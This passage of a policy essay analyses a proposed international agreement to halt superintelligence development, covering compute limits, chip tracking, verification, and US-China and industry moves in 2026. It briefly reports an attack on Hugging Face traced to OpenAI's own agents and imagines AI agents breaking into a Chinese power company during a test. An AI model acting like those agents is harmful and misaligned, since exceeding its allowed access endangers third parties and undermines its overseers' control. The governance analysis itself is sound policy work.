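*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) describes what a strict agreement might contain. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Each member would write the same rules into its own law and let the others verify its compliance. Barnett based his plan for restraint on this proposal.

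| Part | What it requires | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | No training run above 10²⁴ operations, and official oversight of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Stops developers from building more dangerous models |
| Consolidated chips | Owners move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared data centres | Lets inspectors know where to look |
| Monitoring | Inspectors and equipment check what the chips are doing and whether anyone has tampered with them | Catches forbidden training |
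| Tracking of new chips | Officials follow chips from the factory to a monitored data centre | Prevents secret stockpiles |
| Limits on research | No work that makes AI generally more capable or makes it easier to train across many small sites | Keeps the training limit effective |

The proposal restricts research as well as chips because the two restrictions depend on each other. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, a cluster of 16 H100s would take almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors can safely ignore clusters of that size. But if researchers found a way to train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the computation, the same cluster could do it in under three weeks.

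Scher and colleagues propose a limit on training compute that is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which would require developers to stop frontier training entirely. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

A government could build the means to halt AI development, which Barnett and Scher call an "Off Switch", without committing to a halt. To build it, each government would have to show its rivals where its computers are. That is a real concession even if nobody ever uses the switch, so Barnett and Scher are too optimistic in thinking that it "should be uncontroversial" for humanity to have one. But the concession is much smaller than a moratorium, and a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could still accept it as insurance.

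### What states can and cannot check

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an August 2026 essay, argues that verification would let the two countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. It cites nuclear arms control as a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Utah and American inspectors lived beside one in Votkinsk, and both groups checked what left the plants.

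Chip factories and large data centres suit inspection because they are few and hard to move. Cottier and Bye could estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger from outside only to within a factor of four, whereas inspectors inside could count the chips. Inspectors would find it harder to tell forbidden training from permitted use.

Hidden chips are a more serious problem. A 30-day training run at the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 960 H100s, a hundredth of what a 10²⁶ run needs. They would draw about 1.3 megawatts, as much as many ordinary industrial buildings. A stricter limit therefore gives more protection against dangerous models but is harder to verify, and every improvement in training methods makes that trade-off worse.

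A state that has declared every chip may still be unable to prove it, because its rivals will wonder whether it has hidden more in its military bases. It also could not prove that it had deleted a model. If two countries each had a dangerous model when they signed an agreement, each would have to assume that the other had kept its model, so an agreement is much easier to verify before such models exist.

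Secret research is also hard to rule out, but Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit top researchers for it without attracting attention. If a dozen of them stopped publishing and moved to the same city, for example, foreign intelligence services would probably notice.

States may not need to detect every violation to deter cheating. A government considering it has to weigh the chance that a smuggler, an engineer or a defector will expose the violation. If exposure would bring its rival back into the race at once, even moderately good detection could deter it. But a government that expected a decisive advantage within weeks might take the risk.

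### Sovereignty, secrecy and concentration of power

Congress would be hard to persuade to allow foreign inspectors into American laboratories, but Beijing may be more open to inspections than many people assume. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects some civilian nuclear facilities in China, alongside Chinese agencies that are not independent of the Party. An AI agreement might work there in the same way, relying on competent officials and checks that foreigners can verify instead of an independent regulator. Several Chinese participants in Shanghai told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the IAEA's work.

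China and the other recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors, and they keep their weapons sites closed. The same exception would be more damaging in an AI agreement. A military data centre can train the same models as a commercial one, so a state that kept inspectors out of its bases could use them to exceed the agreement's limit on training.

Secrecy also matters to companies. An inspector who can see what a cluster is doing might learn valuable training methods, and a foreign government would be tempted to send skilled engineers as inspectors for that purpose. Equipment that reported only whether a training run was permitted would reduce this danger, but both sides would have to trust it. The early stages of an agreement are therefore likely to rely on cruder checks that reveal less, such as counting chips and measuring electricity use.

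Some critics worry more about the agreement itself than about cheating. A body that decides who may train advanced AI would hold enormous power, and under this proposal the two strongest states would lead it. They could use the rules to stop anyone else from catching up. Even Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, do not rate this risk as low. Published rules, a voice for smaller states and a requirement to renew the limits every few years would reduce the risk, but they would also make the agreement easier to abandon. An unrestrained race could also concentrate power, because the country or company that won might hold more of it than any inspectorate.

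### What the companies asked for in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could help the world coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before.

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories, who numbered 1,293 by mid-September according to Perez, included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. They wanted the option of a slowdown, much as Barnett and Scher do, but did not ask for one to begin. This may explain why people with very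 different views of the danger could sign.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow down because AI was speeding up its own development, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong. He thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well. He proposed three steps:

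1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need the government's help to do this without breaking antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

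*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, agreed the same day that AI development should slow down. Perez adds that Altman also committed OpenAI to the outside evaluators. Musk agreed even though Giansiracusa had named him as the person who would never do so. But supporting a slowdown on social media is not the same as slowing training, and none of the four leaders could bind a Chinese developer.

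Amodei calls the evaluators the key to making any commitment verifiable. They could help the US government and rival American companies verify commitments, but they would do less to reassure Beijing, which has no obvious reason to trust an American nonprofit working inside an American company. To reassure Beijing, Chinese or international inspectors would need some access of their own, or at least a way to test the evaluators' findings.

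Amodei also says developers could slow down without giving up America's lead. This makes the plan more appealing to the US government, but gives China less reason to accept it.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have promised much less than the companies requested. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments whose restraint matters most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

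Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is very short for a treaty, and the UN's members disagree about the purpose. Graylin reports that when all of them met in Geneva in July to discuss AI governance, most non-government groups prioritised safety, while governments prioritised the skills and computing capacity they lacked. China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. It concentrates on training and infrastructure for poorer countries and does not limit anyone's AI development.

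The United States and China have made more progress with each other, though from almost nothing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | At a summit in Beijing, the two countries agree to start new talks on AI safety |
| September | Officials hold the first dialogue on AI, as part of trade talks in the United States |
| 23–25 September | During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agree to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
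| 19 November | In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agree on "minimum guardrails" and on keeping humans involved in military decisions |
| Mid-December | Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami |

Former American officials argued in July that the talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That knowledge would help a little in checking compliance with an agreement. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). If they tested models in similar ways, they could later agree on a limit that meant the same thing in both countries.

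The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington could quickly tell them otherwise. But OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so the channel will be useful only if developers find out what happened and tell their government in time. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

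Graylin and colleagues cite a useful precedent, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies adopted rules and signals to avoid collisions. The two sides remained enemies and kept building warships. A similar agreement on AI could begin with shared terms for describing incidents and common tests. Like the naval agreement, it would reduce the risk of accidents without slowing the competition.

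The promise about military decisions is broader than the one Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. These commitments are quite different, but both are hard to check because an outsider can't see who approved an attack, and neither limits how capable a model may become.

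The limits of the Shenzhen meeting were visible the same day. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hold back innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The two leaders discussed superintelligence but not how to define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Commerce Department also tightened its chip controls that week. Analysts told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), that the new controls and changing politics in Washington would test the improved relations.

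Xi sounds more favourable to an agreement than Trump does, but Beijing has given up little so far. Graylin found that Chinese regulators still mostly understand AI safety as control over information, and that proposals about AI escaping human control were unlikely to win their support. Cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons looked more promising. An agreement is likely to start with those dangers and cover the pace of development later, if at all.

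### Why allies want models of their own

The June 2026 order treated a British hospital and a Chinese military laboratory alike, because both were foreign. American security officials may have seen the order as a temporary precaution, but politicians in Britain and France saw that Washington could, without consulting them, remove a tool their countries relied on.

Before the June order, countries already wanted their own models to support industry, create jobs and work well in their own languages. In February 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion plan for very large AI data centres, and that August South Korea chose five teams to develop national models. The order added a security argument, which is harder for a finance minister to dismiss when the national model is worse than the American one.

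Chinese open-weight models offered another way to avoid depending on Washington, but Beijing may restrict those too. Semafor described the two countries as building a "silicon curtain" around their best technology, and pointed out that Chinese restrictions would undermine Beijing's claim to offer poorer countries a cheaper and more open alternative. Now that both governments have considered such controls, other countries have a stronger case for building their own models.

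National models make an international agreement harder to reach because every country with one has something to lose, even if its model is not at the frontier. In 2025 Swiss universities published Apertus, a public model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Under their agreement, Switzerland could keep using Apertus but could not train a successor of the same size.

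The United States also needs its allies to make any agreement work, because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. It cannot track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre unless these governments cooperate. If they conclude that American controls mainly serve American companies, they will have less reason to help.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a possible model. Most states promised not to build nuclear weapons and in return kept a right to civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement could similarly guarantee allies access to frontier models if they stayed below the training limit. After June 2026, allies would probably want more than a promise. One option would be to keep copies of the weights in data centres on their own territory, so that a letter from the US commerce secretary could not cut them off in an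 evening, though each additional copy would increase the risk of theft.
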